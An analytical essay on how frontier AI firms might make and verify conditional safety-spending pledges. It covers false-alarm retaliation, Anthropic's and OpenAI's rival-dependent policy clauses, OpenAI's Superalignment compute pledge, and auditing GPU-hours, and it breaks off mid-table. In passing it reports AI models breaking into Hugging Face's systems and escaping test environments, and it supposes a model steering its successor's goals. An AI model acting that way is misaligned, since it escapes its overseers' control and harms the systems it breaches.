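The formula assumes that rivals can still respond after they discover a breach. If a firm could win the race by cheating undetected for a few quarters, it would never suffer the loss that is supposed to deter it. Monitoring would then have to detect preparations for a breach, or an outside body would have to impose a penalty that still mattered to the winner.

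### False alarms and temporary retaliation

So far the firms have made no mistakes about who cheated. Now suppose that each quarter an audit has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly finding any given honest firm in breach, perhaps because two firms account for the same security team differently or a delivery of chips arrives a few weeks late. The chance of at least one false alarm among five honest firms is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 per cent a quarter, and 64 per cent over a year. If any alarm ended cooperation for good, cooperation would last little more than a year on average, even if nobody cheated.

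The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter analysed this problem in 1984 with a model of a cartel whose members agree to limit production to keep prices high. Members can see the market price but not how much the others produce, and a low price may mean that someone has cheated or that customers are buying less. When the price falls below a trigger level, all members raise production for a fixed number of periods and then return to the agreement.

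Temporary retaliation can deter cheating without destroying the agreement after one mistake. If the agreement works, nobody cheats, so any retaliation punishes firms that did nothing wrong. The firms must still retaliate, because otherwise they would gain by cheating. Firms that agree to spend on safety have the same incentives to cheat as members of a cartel, even though their agreement helps the public instead of harming it.

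The five-firm game shows how long retaliation has to last. Suppose δ is 0.95, an audit at the end of each quarter catches a real breach nine times in ten, and all five firms suspend their safety spending for a set period after any alarm.

| False alarms per firm each quarter | Average time until a false alarm somewhere | Shortest suspension that deters cheating | Share of quarters in which the firms spend |
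|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 quarters | 1 quarter | 95% |
| 5% | 4.4 quarters | 2 quarters | 69% |
| 10% | 2.4 quarters | 3 quarters | 45% |
| 20% | 1.5 quarters | No length is enough | – |

Worse measurement makes alarms more frequent. It also means each suspension has to last longer, because firms that expect frequent suspensions anyway have less to lose by causing one. At a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent, even a permanent suspension would not deter cheating.

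Within these limits, forgiveness and better measurement are substitutes. Suppose the firms retaliate permanently and have a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. They could pay for better audits that reduce the rate to 1 per cent, which would extend cooperation from an average of one year to five. Or they could keep the poor audits and forgive each other after two quarters. Forgiveness needs no extra access to anyone's accounts, but the firms would go without shared safety spending in almost a third of all quarters. Research teams may disband if they lose their budgets for six months at a time.

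The firms could also require a second audit before acting. If the errors in the two audits were independent, the false-alarm rate would drop from 5 per cent to 0.25 per cent for each firm, and the five firms together would have one false alarm every 20 years on average. But if the second audit took another quarter, it would use one of the two quarters available at a δ of 0.7. A second audit would also help little if both auditors used the same ambiguous definition of safety spending. In a fast-moving industry, a precise definition is probably more useful than repeated audits because it reduces mistakes without adding delay.

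Unlike the members of Green and Porter's cartel, AI firms can use an auditor to identify the firm that appears to have fallen short. The others can then ask for an explanation or penalize that firm alone, as participants do in experiments with punishment, instead of cutting their own spending.

### How company policies depend on rivals

The safety frameworks of the two best-known frontier developers include clauses that depend on what rivals do. These clauses concern procedures and acceptable risk, such as when to delay a model, and none ties one firm's safety budget to another's. They are still the best available evidence of how AI companies practise conditional cooperation.

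Anthropic's earlier policy did not depend on what other developers did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. In February 2026 it replaced this commitment with version 3.0 of the policy, in which it argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

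The new policy distinguishes between measures Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its rivals do and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. An appendix describes three situations in which rivals' conduct affects what Anthropic will do.

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic requires | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
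| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| One competitor has a better protection | Strong evidence that it is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |

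"Highly capable" roughly means a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July and kept the appendix on competitors in version 3.4.

Anthropic needs different information in each situation. It has to know how capable its rivals' models are to tell whether it is ahead, and how well their safety measures work to tell whether those measures are strong. An audit of safety spending would be only indirect evidence of how well the measures work, and would not help Anthropic judge the models' capabilities.

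The promise to match competitors also depends on evidence about all of them. If there were four relevant rivals and an 80 per cent chance of getting strong evidence about each, the chance of getting it about all four would be 41 per cent. A single secretive or careless rival can release Anthropic from this commitment. Anthropic acknowledges in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies and will have to use its judgment.

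OpenAI starts from the opposite default. In April 2025, in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company announced that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it would

- rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed
- publicly acknowledge the adjustment
- assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
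- still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective"

OpenAI would therefore keep its requirements until it confirmed that a rival had behaved worse, while Anthropic would accept the stricter standard only after it had strong evidence that its rivals had behaved well, unless it was clearly ahead. The difference matters most when firms know little about each other. If nobody could verify anything, developers who all followed OpenAI's rule would keep their safeguards, whereas developers who all followed Anthropic's rule for competitors with strong measures would wait for proof from each other, and none would be obliged to delay. The conditional cooperators in Zurich acted more in line with OpenAI's rule, since on average they contributed something before they knew what anyone else had done.

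OpenAI's clause has some features that should make retaliation work well in theory. A release is public, so the detection lag is short. If OpenAI announces that it is lowering a requirement in response to a rival, other firms are less likely to mistake the response for a fresh breach. The retaliation is also limited, because the company promises to keep some of its restraint. But a dangerous model that a rival uses only internally would not trigger the clause. And none of the four conditions provides for restoring the original requirements if the rival improves, whereas the firms in Green and Porter's model know in advance when they will return to cooperation.

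The clause drew criticism when it appeared (Fortune, 2025), and it may not last in this form. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August, the company was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Anthropic's position on an industry-wide slowdown is also conditional. In June 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* reported that the company thought a slowdown could have benefits if its global peers agreed to it and it could be enforced. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators unilaterally, and OpenAI said it would do the same. But he wanted the leading companies to agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help,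 as the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* describes.

The prospectus that Anthropic filed in October for its public share offering repeats this division. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from it that the company would accept embedded evaluators but would not pace its development unless the rest of the industry did too. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* quotes a warning to investors that Anthropic's safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to competitors without similar constraints. The warning confirms that the company regards those measures as a competitive disadvantage, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic intends to drop them, because companies use a prospectus to list everything that might go wrong.

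### Prudent reciprocity or a ready excuse

These clauses can be read as prudent reciprocity. A firm that spends on safety when its rivals do not gives them an advantage, which in a race may decide who builds the most powerful systems. On this view, an unconditional promise to pause is admirable but unlikely to survive serious competition, and rivals learn more from a conditional promise that the firm will keep.

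Anthropic's clauses cover good behaviour by competitors as well as bad. The company promises to raise its standards if its competitors raise theirs, which gives those competitors some reason to raise them. It adds in the appendix that such commitments may help to avoid a race to the bottom if other developers invest in visibly demonstrating that they prioritise safety.

On a less charitable reading, the clauses give firms a ready excuse. A company can nearly always find a competitor whose safety measures look weak or whose conduct it can't verify. Anthropic decides for itself whether the evidence is strong enough, and OpenAI decides for itself whether the risk landscape has changed. Neither has to convince an outsider before it acts. This leaves plenty of room for the self-serving bias that appeared even among students counting tokens.

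The timing of Anthropic's change supports this reading to some extent. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive defended the change by arguing that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Yet Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that no developer had paused for safety while others moved forward. It gave up its unconditional promise before any rival had taken advantage of that promise, because it expected to need to. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive" and argued that the earlier text was clearly presented as unconditional.

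Commercial pressure makes the excuse more tempting. According to TechCentral.ie, Anthropic has committed to pay at least $417 billion to rent chips and servers, however its business performs. More than 80 per cent of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. A company in that position would lose a great deal by delaying a new model.

OpenAI paused in September without knowing what its rivals were doing, which weakens the claim that no company can slow down alone. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company also held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Both decisions came after OpenAI's own models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, so the decisions may have protected OpenAI as much as the public. They also don't show that OpenAI would hold back for long while rivals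 gained ground.

As written, OpenAI's clause is closer to prudent reciprocity, because it keeps OpenAI's safeguards in place when the firm doesn't know what its rivals are doing. Anthropic's promise to match competitors' safety measures requires little while reliable evidence about those measures is scarce, but would require much more if monitoring improved. A firm that wanted an excuse to do less on safety would have little reason to help rivals see what it was doing. Anthropic's offer to admit outside evaluators without waiting for other firms is therefore some evidence of good faith, although rivals would learn only what the evaluators can report.

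Outsiders can already test one of Anthropic's conditional promises. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models with no live internet access, and has restructured its research systems accordingly. Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match this measure if it is a significant improvement on Anthropic's own protections and would cost Anthropic no more to adopt. Journalists, investors and embedded evaluators could ask whether Anthropic has made that effort and, if not, which condition it believes OpenAI's measure fails to meet.

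## What counts as safety spending, and what firms spend

Firms can match each other's safety spending only if they count it in roughly the same way. OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent of its compute is the industry's best-known spending pledge, and more than three years later people still disagree about what the company promised.

### OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge

OpenAI made the pledge on 5 July 2023, when it announced a research team called Superalignment under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend, and the team was to work out how to align systems much smarter than humans. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem.

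OpenAI did not disclose how much compute it had secured, so outsiders could not calculate a fifth of it. "Secured" might include chips that the company had ordered but not yet received. It was also unclear whether the compute was for the new team alone, because OpenAI promised it to "this effort" just after introducing the team but later wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. OpenAI did specify that the new team's work would be in addition to existing work to make products such as ChatGPT safer.

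Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites a source close to the team who complained that OpenAI never explained how it would calculate the 20 per cent. The pledge could have meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 per cent a year for three years and the rest in the fourth.

For example, suppose the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 provides 100 units a year, and the company's total compute triples every year. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, OpenAI's spending on compute has been growing at about that rate.

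| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of OpenAI's total compute in year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0.7% |
| 5 per cent every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.2% |
| Most of it in the last year | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 0.5% |

The most demanding reading requires four times as much compute as the other two, but under all three, the pledge would cover less than 1 per cent of OpenAI's compute by the fourth year.

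In practice the team got much less than it expected. Six people familiar with its work told Kahn that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for chips, although its total never came close to 20 per cent. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and let researchers ask for extra "flex" capacity in between, but it routinely turned down the team's flex requests. Most of the sources thought the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, then lost his influence when Altman returned. One source thought the team had been short of compute from the start.

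Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other parts of the company.

According to Tech Brew, a later New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz found that the team had received only 1 to 2 per cent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) covered the investigation in April. Older chips do fewer calculations per hour, so if the figure counts chips, the team's share of computing power may have been even lower. The two investigations may have relied on some of the same people, but Leike made his complaint under his own name.

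OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. In a letter to US senators in the summer of 2024, it wrote that the commitment had always applied to safety efforts across the company and that the company was still upholding it. The 2023 announcement partly supports this, since OpenAI had expected many teams to contribute. But the letter described the purpose as "AI safety", which is much broader than aligning superintelligence and could include the work on current products that OpenAI had originally presented as separate.

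The reports are good evidence that OpenAI denied the team resources it had led people to expect. They don't prove that it broke the pledge as written, because the four years run until July 2027 and OpenAI could still claim that it meant to provide most of the compute at the end. This makes the pledge nearly useless to a conditional cooperator, because cheating could go undetected for 16 quarters. In the earlier example with five firms, a firm that saw a 10 per cent chance each quarter of the game ending would cheat if detection took more than nine quarters.

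No single team took over Superalignment's work. After Leike left, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company would emphasize testing models under development much more than theories about how to control future ones. By November 2026, OpenAI was describing its safety work as a series of protections for each model: isolated test environments during research, close monitoring while staff use the model, and safeguards against misuse after release.

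OpenAI's monitoring is the source of a second "20 per cent" figure, which people may confuse with the first. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20 per cent to the compute needed for the work it covers, and that the company does not plan to charge customers for the extra compute. The system covers certain training runs and tests of the most capable models, along with all use of the Astra model. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that the figure is not 20 per cent of OpenAI's chips, budget or researchers, and that the overhead varies with the task.

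On the assumptions in the table, OpenAI would have 2,700 units of compute in the fourth year. Monitoring 4 per cent of that, or 108 units, would add an overhead of about 22 units, more than the most demanding reading of the pledge requires. If monitoring counted towards the pledge, OpenAI could therefore meet that year's target without doing any research on superintelligence.

### Money, compute, staff and publications

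Money is the most familiar measure, and companies already have to keep accounts. But the same sum can pay for very different amounts of work. Denain and Wu point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026) that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final training runs because of failed jobs, debugging and idle time between runs. A safety team that runs many small experiments may therefore get less computation per dollar than a team training the next product.

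Compute is closer to what researchers need, but the share that goes to safety depends heavily on the total used for comparison. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024, of which roughly $500 million went on the final training runs of released models. Most of the rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and basic research. If OpenAI had spent $100 million on compute for safety that year, it could have called this 2 per cent of its R&D compute or 20 per cent of what it spent on final training runs.

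The Superalignment team had about 25 members, so a count of staff would have made it look healthy even while its requests for chips were failing. Headcount is also becoming a weaker measure of safety effort as AI systems do more of the work. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that in September 2026 Claude models wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase. A safety team of ten with plenty of compute for AI agents may now get more done than a team of fifty without it.

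Outsiders can count publications without the firm's help. One count, made in January 2026, covered 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. It used a Gemini model to estimate from each title how likely the work was to concern safety, then fitted a trend for each company. Safety's share of publications rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic.

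These trends are weak evidence of effort, and the author acknowledged that the link between publications and effort was doubtful. The count left out many posts on Anthropic's separate alignment blog, and DeepMind's many scientific publications unrelated to its frontier models lower its safety share. A short blog post counted as much as a long project. AI companies also rarely publish research that would help competitors build better models, so safety probably makes up a larger share of their publications than of their work. Anthropic's decline may just mean that it began writing more about its products.

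Compute is probably the best single measure of the four for research on frontier models, provided a firm also reports staff numbers and adjusts for the age of its chips. Money is a better measure for security, which depends more on people and equipment.

### One firm with three safety budgets

Even if firms agreed to measure safety investment by money spent, they would still have to agree on which work counts. Suppose a firm has an annual budget of $1,000 million and spends some of it on the following work.

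| Work | Cost | Running total | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | $30 million | $30 million | 3% |
| Security: protecting models from theft and containing them during tests | $70 million | $100 million | 10% |
| Other work on model behaviour: training models to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and make fewer mistakes | $200 million | $300 million | 30% |

The firm could defend any of these figures. Counting only alignment research leaves out containment, even though several companies' models have broken out of their test environments. Counting all work on model behaviour includes a lot of work that customers would pay for anyway.

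The total is also open to argument. If $400 million of the budget pays for running models for customers, the firm might exclude it and compare its safety spending with the remaining $600 million. The safety shares then rise to 5, 17 and 50 per cent. The firm can therefore report anything from 3 to 50 per cent using only real expenses.

This makes comparisons between firms unreliable. A rival of the same size that counted only alignment research and reported 10 per cent would be spending $100 million on it, more than three times as much as the firm that reported 30 per cent. Firms could solve this without agreeing on a single definition if each published its total budget and separate amounts for alignment research, security and other work on model behaviour. Others could then add up the categories they care about.

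### Relabelling, additionality and mixed work

If a firm can choose its definition of safety spending after making a pledge, it can meet the pledge by relabelling existing work. Suppose the firm in the table reports a safety share of 10 per cent and promises 25 per cent within a year. It could move $150 million of work on model behaviour from "product quality" to "safety" and announce that it had met the pledge, without changing the work itself.

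One remedy is to make the firm recalculate earlier years whenever it changes its definition. If last year's share also rises to 25 per cent under the new definition, the increase came from relabelling. Vague terms make relabelling harder to catch. According to Tech Brew, Altman told the New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". If a pledge included safety-adjacent work, a firm could count almost any project towards it.

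Additionality is harder to establish than relabelling of existing work, because it depends on what the firm would have done without the pledge. Suppose a firm spends $100 million on safety this year, promises $150 million next year and keeps its promise. If it would have raised spending to $130 million anyway, because customers demanded it and state laws required it, the pledge added only $20 million. Nobody can observe the $130 million, and the firm has an incentive to understate it.

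For a company that grows very fast, the share of its spending that went to safety in the past is a better baseline than the amount. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A fifth of the 2023 amount would be $87 million, or about 0.2 per cent of Anthropic's current annual rate of compute spending. Almost any safety budget would therefore look like a large increase over a 2023 amount.

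Additionality matters most to someone asking whether pledges work, and less to a rival deciding whether to match a firm's contribution, because the rival benefits from shared safety research whatever the firm's reason for funding it.

Much of the work also serves both safety and capability. OpenAI's 2023 announcement cited reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to help train it, as a current alignment technique. The same training makes a chatbot more useful to paying customers. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that most research probably mixes the two and that a regulator would struggle to separate them because the companies know much more about the work.

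A pledge could count a fixed fraction of mixed work as safety spending. If the invented firm counted half of the $200 million it spent on other work on model behaviour, its safety share would be 20 per cent. Any fraction is somewhat arbitrary, but firms' figures would be comparable if they all used the same one.

AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to publish nearly everything they do with their safety compute, including the code, which would avoid the need to define what counts as safety spending. A company that used this compute to improve its own models would pay the whole cost and share the results with its competitors, so it would have little reason to try.

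A company may keep its most advanced code out of experiments that it has to publish, which would make the research less relevant to its most capable models. AI Futures Project would therefore let companies withhold some details, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and let outside auditors approve further exceptions. Security spending would still need separate treatment, because publishing how a firm protects its models helps people trying to steal them.

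These problems suggest what OpenAI would have needed to put in its pledge for others to hold the company to it:

- the amount of compute secured by July 2023, in units that take account of the chips' speed
- the amount due each quarter
- the kinds of work that count, and the fraction of mixed work
- what OpenAI was already spending on that work

The company may have had commercial reasons not to disclose the total, but it could still have given the figures to an external auditor to check.

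### What AI companies report spending

The published breakdowns of AI companies' costs show spending on compute and staff but do not list safety separately. Epoch AI compiled figures for Anthropic from press reports, and for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai from the disclosures required for their IPOs.

| Share of expenses | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
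|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for R&D | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for running models for users | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | – | 27% | 15% |

Safety work could be in any of these rows. A safety researcher's salary is a staff cost, their experiments use R&D compute, and monitoring customers for misuse may add to the cost of running the models. The Anthropic figures are uncertain because they rest on second-hand reports of its projections near the end of the year.

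Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October 2026 offered a better chance of finding a safety figure. The company describes itself as committed to AI safety on the first pages of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. That duty concerns how directors make decisions and sets no minimum for safety spending.

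Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* combines figures from the prospectus with its own estimates to show how Anthropic used its compute in the first half of 2026.

| Use | Cost | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $2.38 billion | 27% |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.64 billion | 7% |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $5.93 billion | 66% |
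| Total | $8.95 billion | 100% |

No separate figure for safety spending has surfaced from Anthropic's prospectus. Tom's Hardware lists the three main costs as serving customers, R&D, and sales and marketing. None of the ten main takeaways from Mowshowitz's close reading of the filing is a safety budget. Readers could have missed a figure in a document of nearly 440 pages, but they would probably have noticed one that Anthropic wanted investors to see.

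Anthropic might not find it easy to report what share of its compute goes to safety. According to Tom's Hardware, the company runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how much goes to training, research and customers. To report a safety share, it would have to label individual computing jobs by purpose, and somebody would have to check the labels.

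The prospectus also contains other amounts that might count as safety spending under a broad definition. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* mentions a $200 million commitment to work with governments on how AI changes economies and society. This work is not aimed at making Anthropic's models less dangerous, so it is not safety investment.

Anthropic has also issued a much larer sum in shares, almost 847 million of them, to a public benefit subsidiary. At the $74 a share that Mint used, they are worth about $63 billion, seven times Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of the year. But Anthropic wholly owns the subsidiary, and the shares fund no research until someone sells them and spends the money on it.

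If a company delays a model out of caution and loses $1 billion in sales, its accounts show lower revenue but no extra safety spending. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports one such case from the prospectus: the company delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns.

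In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz discusses similar sacrifices that Amodei listed, including delaying the Mythos model and aggressively filtering questions about biology. He agrees that they were expensive but thinks Anthropic had little choice in several cases. Lost revenue is therefore even harder to credit to a pledge than spending is, because an outsider has to estimate both the size of the loss and what else the company could have done.

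### How much firms should spend

In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors urged companies to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use, comparable to what they spend on making AI more capable. Their argument rests on balance between the two kinds of spending, not on an estimate of what the research would cost.

In August 2026, AI Futures Project proposed that the US government require frontier developers to spend at least 25 per cent of their compute on published safety research, or donate that compute to outside safety organisations. Another 70 per cent would go to running models for customers, leaving 5 per cent for making models more capable. A company could also commit to this split voluntarily, but would be unlikely to do so alone.

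The 25 per cent figure comes from AI Futures Project's plan to slow down AI development. Companies could use only 5 per cent of their compute to advance capabilities and would use the rest to earn revenue or improve safety. The safety share would start at about 5 per cent, low enough to do little harm if companies secretly used all of it to improve their models, and would rise if the rules worked. In its forecasts, AI Futures Project assumes that spending 25 per cent of compute on safety would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5 per cent on them directly.

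Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026 show roughly what these proposals would mean.

| Proposal | Applied to | Amount for six months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent, as a starting point | All compute | $0.45 billion |
| 25 per cent | All compute | $2.24 billion |
| One third | Compute for training, research and internal use | $1.98 billion |

For Anthropic, a third of R&D and a quarter of all compute come to similar amounts. Bengio's proposal would cost more than the table shows, since R&D budgets also include salaries. The AI Futures Project plan would still be far more disruptive, because Anthropic used at most 34 per cent of its compute for customers, including free users, and would have to double that share to reach 70 per cent.

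A proposal from November 2026 also sets the safety share at 25 per cent of compute, but applies it only once a firm's models reach a stated level of capability. This suits a voluntary pledge because a firm gives up little today and commits itself to more when its models become more dangerous. A rival that is further behind also doesn't have to match the share until it reaches that level. However, the firm would need to let others measure its unreleased models, because it could otherwise reach the level without disclosing it.

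In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues also favour a threshold but do not name a share. If automated AI research became likely to pose severe risks, they would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. They are not certain that slowing AI development would do more good than harm, and they recommend preparing for a slowdown without committing to one yet.

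None of these proposals is based on evidence about how much another billion dollars would reduce risk, so a company could defend 10 per cent or 40 per cent about as well as 25. The exact number matters less for conditional cooperation than whether several firms accept the same one and count spending in the same way, although a number set too low would give careless firms a respectable excuse for spending too little.

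### Why spending is a poor proxy for safety

Many people would object that the public cares whether AI is safe, not how much companies spend on safety. AI Futures Project accepts this objection to its own proposal, calling compute shares an imperfect proxy for lower risk. It would eventually prefer to have independent assessors estimate how dangerous each company's activities are, with a legal limit on the estimated danger.

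Its examples describe safety measures that a spending target would miss. A company might choose a type of model that is easier to understand but ten times less efficient. This could reduce the risk a great deal, but the extra cost would look like ordinary training. Or a company might discover that its model was trying to make its successor share its goals. The company should stop using the model, but it could meet any spending target without doing so.

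AI Futures Project also describes weaknesses in risk assessments. They depend on judgment, and companies would put pressure on the assessors. A limit on the risk a company may run each month also gives it little reason to pay for alignment research that might take years to produce results. A spending pledge can protect such research, because the money is due whether or not the research makes this month's models safer.

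Extra money also helps only if a lack of money is limiting the work. OpenAI's Superalignment team asked for far less than a fifth of the company's compute and didn't get it, and one of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute blocked the team's more ambitious ideas. However, a team of 25 researchers might not have been able to use a full fifth.

Low spending is more informative than high spending, because a company may waste the money. If a company spends almost nothing on a kind of research that needs large amounts of compute, outsiders can be fairly confident that it isn't doing much of that research.

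## How an auditor can test a spending or compute pledge

Suppose a firm promises that 10 per cent of its research compute will go to safety, and reports a year later that it kept the promise. It has recorded 100 million GPU-hours of research and labelled 10 million of them as safety work. A GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour. An auditor could test the report in seven steps:

1. Fix the definition of safety work and the base year.
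2. Obtain a full inventory of the firm's chips and cloud contracts.
3. Reconcile the inventory with invoices and usage logs.
4. Sample the jobs labelled safety.
5. Search the rest of the firm's compute.
6. Test whether the safety work is additional.
7. Publish an opinion.

### Definition and base year

The firm has to write down what counts as safety work, what counts as research, and how it treats jobs that serve both safety and capability, because these choices can decide whether it meets its pledge. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal from AI Futures Project, gives the example of a company that uses 64 per cent of its compute for capability research, 4 per cent for other research and 4 per cent for misuse checks. If only the other research counts as safety, safety's share of research compute is 6 per cent (4 out of 68). If the company also counts the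 misuse checks as both safety work and research, the share is 11 per cent (8 out of 72), which meets a 10 per cent pledge.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that technical ambiguities in how cost and compute are counted create loopholes in laws that depend on them. A voluntary pledge is probably more exposed to such loopholes, because the firm itself defines what counts.

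The auditor also has to allow for differences between chips. If all 10 million safety hours ran on chips half as fast as the others, they would equal only 5 million hours on the faster chips, and safety's share would be 5.3 per cent. Dean and Larsen would convert all hours into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, and have the company publish its conversion ratios.

Counting arithmetic operations is more exact. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives this formula for the compute that a cloud provider supplies to a customer:

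Compute = peak operations per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

A thousand chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, perform about 3.5 × 10²² operations when they run at 40 per cent of that peak for a day (86,400 seconds). Chips that a firm reserves for its safety team but leaves idle add nothing to this total, whereas they would count towards a pledge measured in reserved GPU-hours. The calculation still depends on the utilization figure, which a firm could overstate for safety jobs.

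Finally, the auditor applies the same definition to the base year, the year before the pledge, to catch relabelling.

### Chips, contracts and invoices

The inventory has to cover both the chips the firm owns and those it rents. An auditor can inspect data centres, read purchase and lease records, and ask suppliers and cloud companies to confirm directly what they delivered, as financial auditors ask banks to confirm a client's balance. The auditor can also compare the inventory with outside estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates of the compute that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI use, including rented capacity. The estimates are too uncertain to prove that a firm has left something out, but an auditor should ask for an explanation if the firm declares half as much compute as Epoch AI estimates.

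Next, before examining individual jobs, the auditor compares the chips' total capacity with the use recorded in the firm's logs. If the firm had 20,000 chips all year, it had 175 million GPU-hours available (20,000 × 8,760). Its logs might show 100 million hours of research, 50 million of serving customers and 13 million of idle time. That leaves 12 million hours unexplained, more than the 10 million allocated to safety. If the unexplained hours were all research, safety's share of research would fall from 10 to 8.9 per cent.

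The auditor can't rely on the firm's own logs alone for this comparison. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) reports that even high-end chips such as the H100 have no built-in way to seal their records, and that whoever controls the machine can reset, forge or suppress the usage counters. The auditor therefore also needs records that the firm can't edit, such as cloud providers' billing data and electricity bills. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that energy use can be converted into a rough estimate of computation. Such an estimate could reveal a large missing cluster, but probably not a shortfall of one or two percentage points in safety's share of compute.

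### Sampling the jobs labelled safety

Suppose the auditor traces the missing hours to broken chips and accepts the total of 100 million hours of research. The auditor then checks whether the 10 million hours labelled safety were spent on safety work. A large firm runs too many jobs for anyone to read them all, so the auditor draws 200 GPU-hours at random and examines the job each belongs to.

The auditor can sample jobs in proportion to the GPU-hours they used, so one that used 1,000 GPU-hours is 1,000 times as likely to be picked as one that used a single GPU-hour. The pledge concerns compute, and if every job had the same chance, the sample could consist mostly of tiny jobs and miss the few that used most of the compute.

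For each job drawn, the auditor reads the code, looks at the data, and asks who ordered the work and what they did with the results. Suppose 30 of the 200 do not meet the definition of safety work:

- The error rate is 30/200, or 15 per cent.
- The standard error is √(0.15 × 0.85/200), or about 2.5 percentage points.
- The margin at 95 per cent confidence is 1.96 times that, or about 5 points, so the true error rate probably lies between 10 and 20 per cent.

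Between 8 and 9 million of the 10 million reported hours were therefore safety work. The mislabelled jobs were still research, so total research hours stay at 100 million and the safety share falls from the reported 10 per cent to 8 to 9 per cent, with a best estimate of 8.5 per cent.

A bigger sample narrows the range and makes it harder to hide a bogus project.

| Draws | Margin at an error rate of 15% | Corrected safety share | Chance of missing a bogus project that used 1% of safety compute |
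|---|---|---|---|
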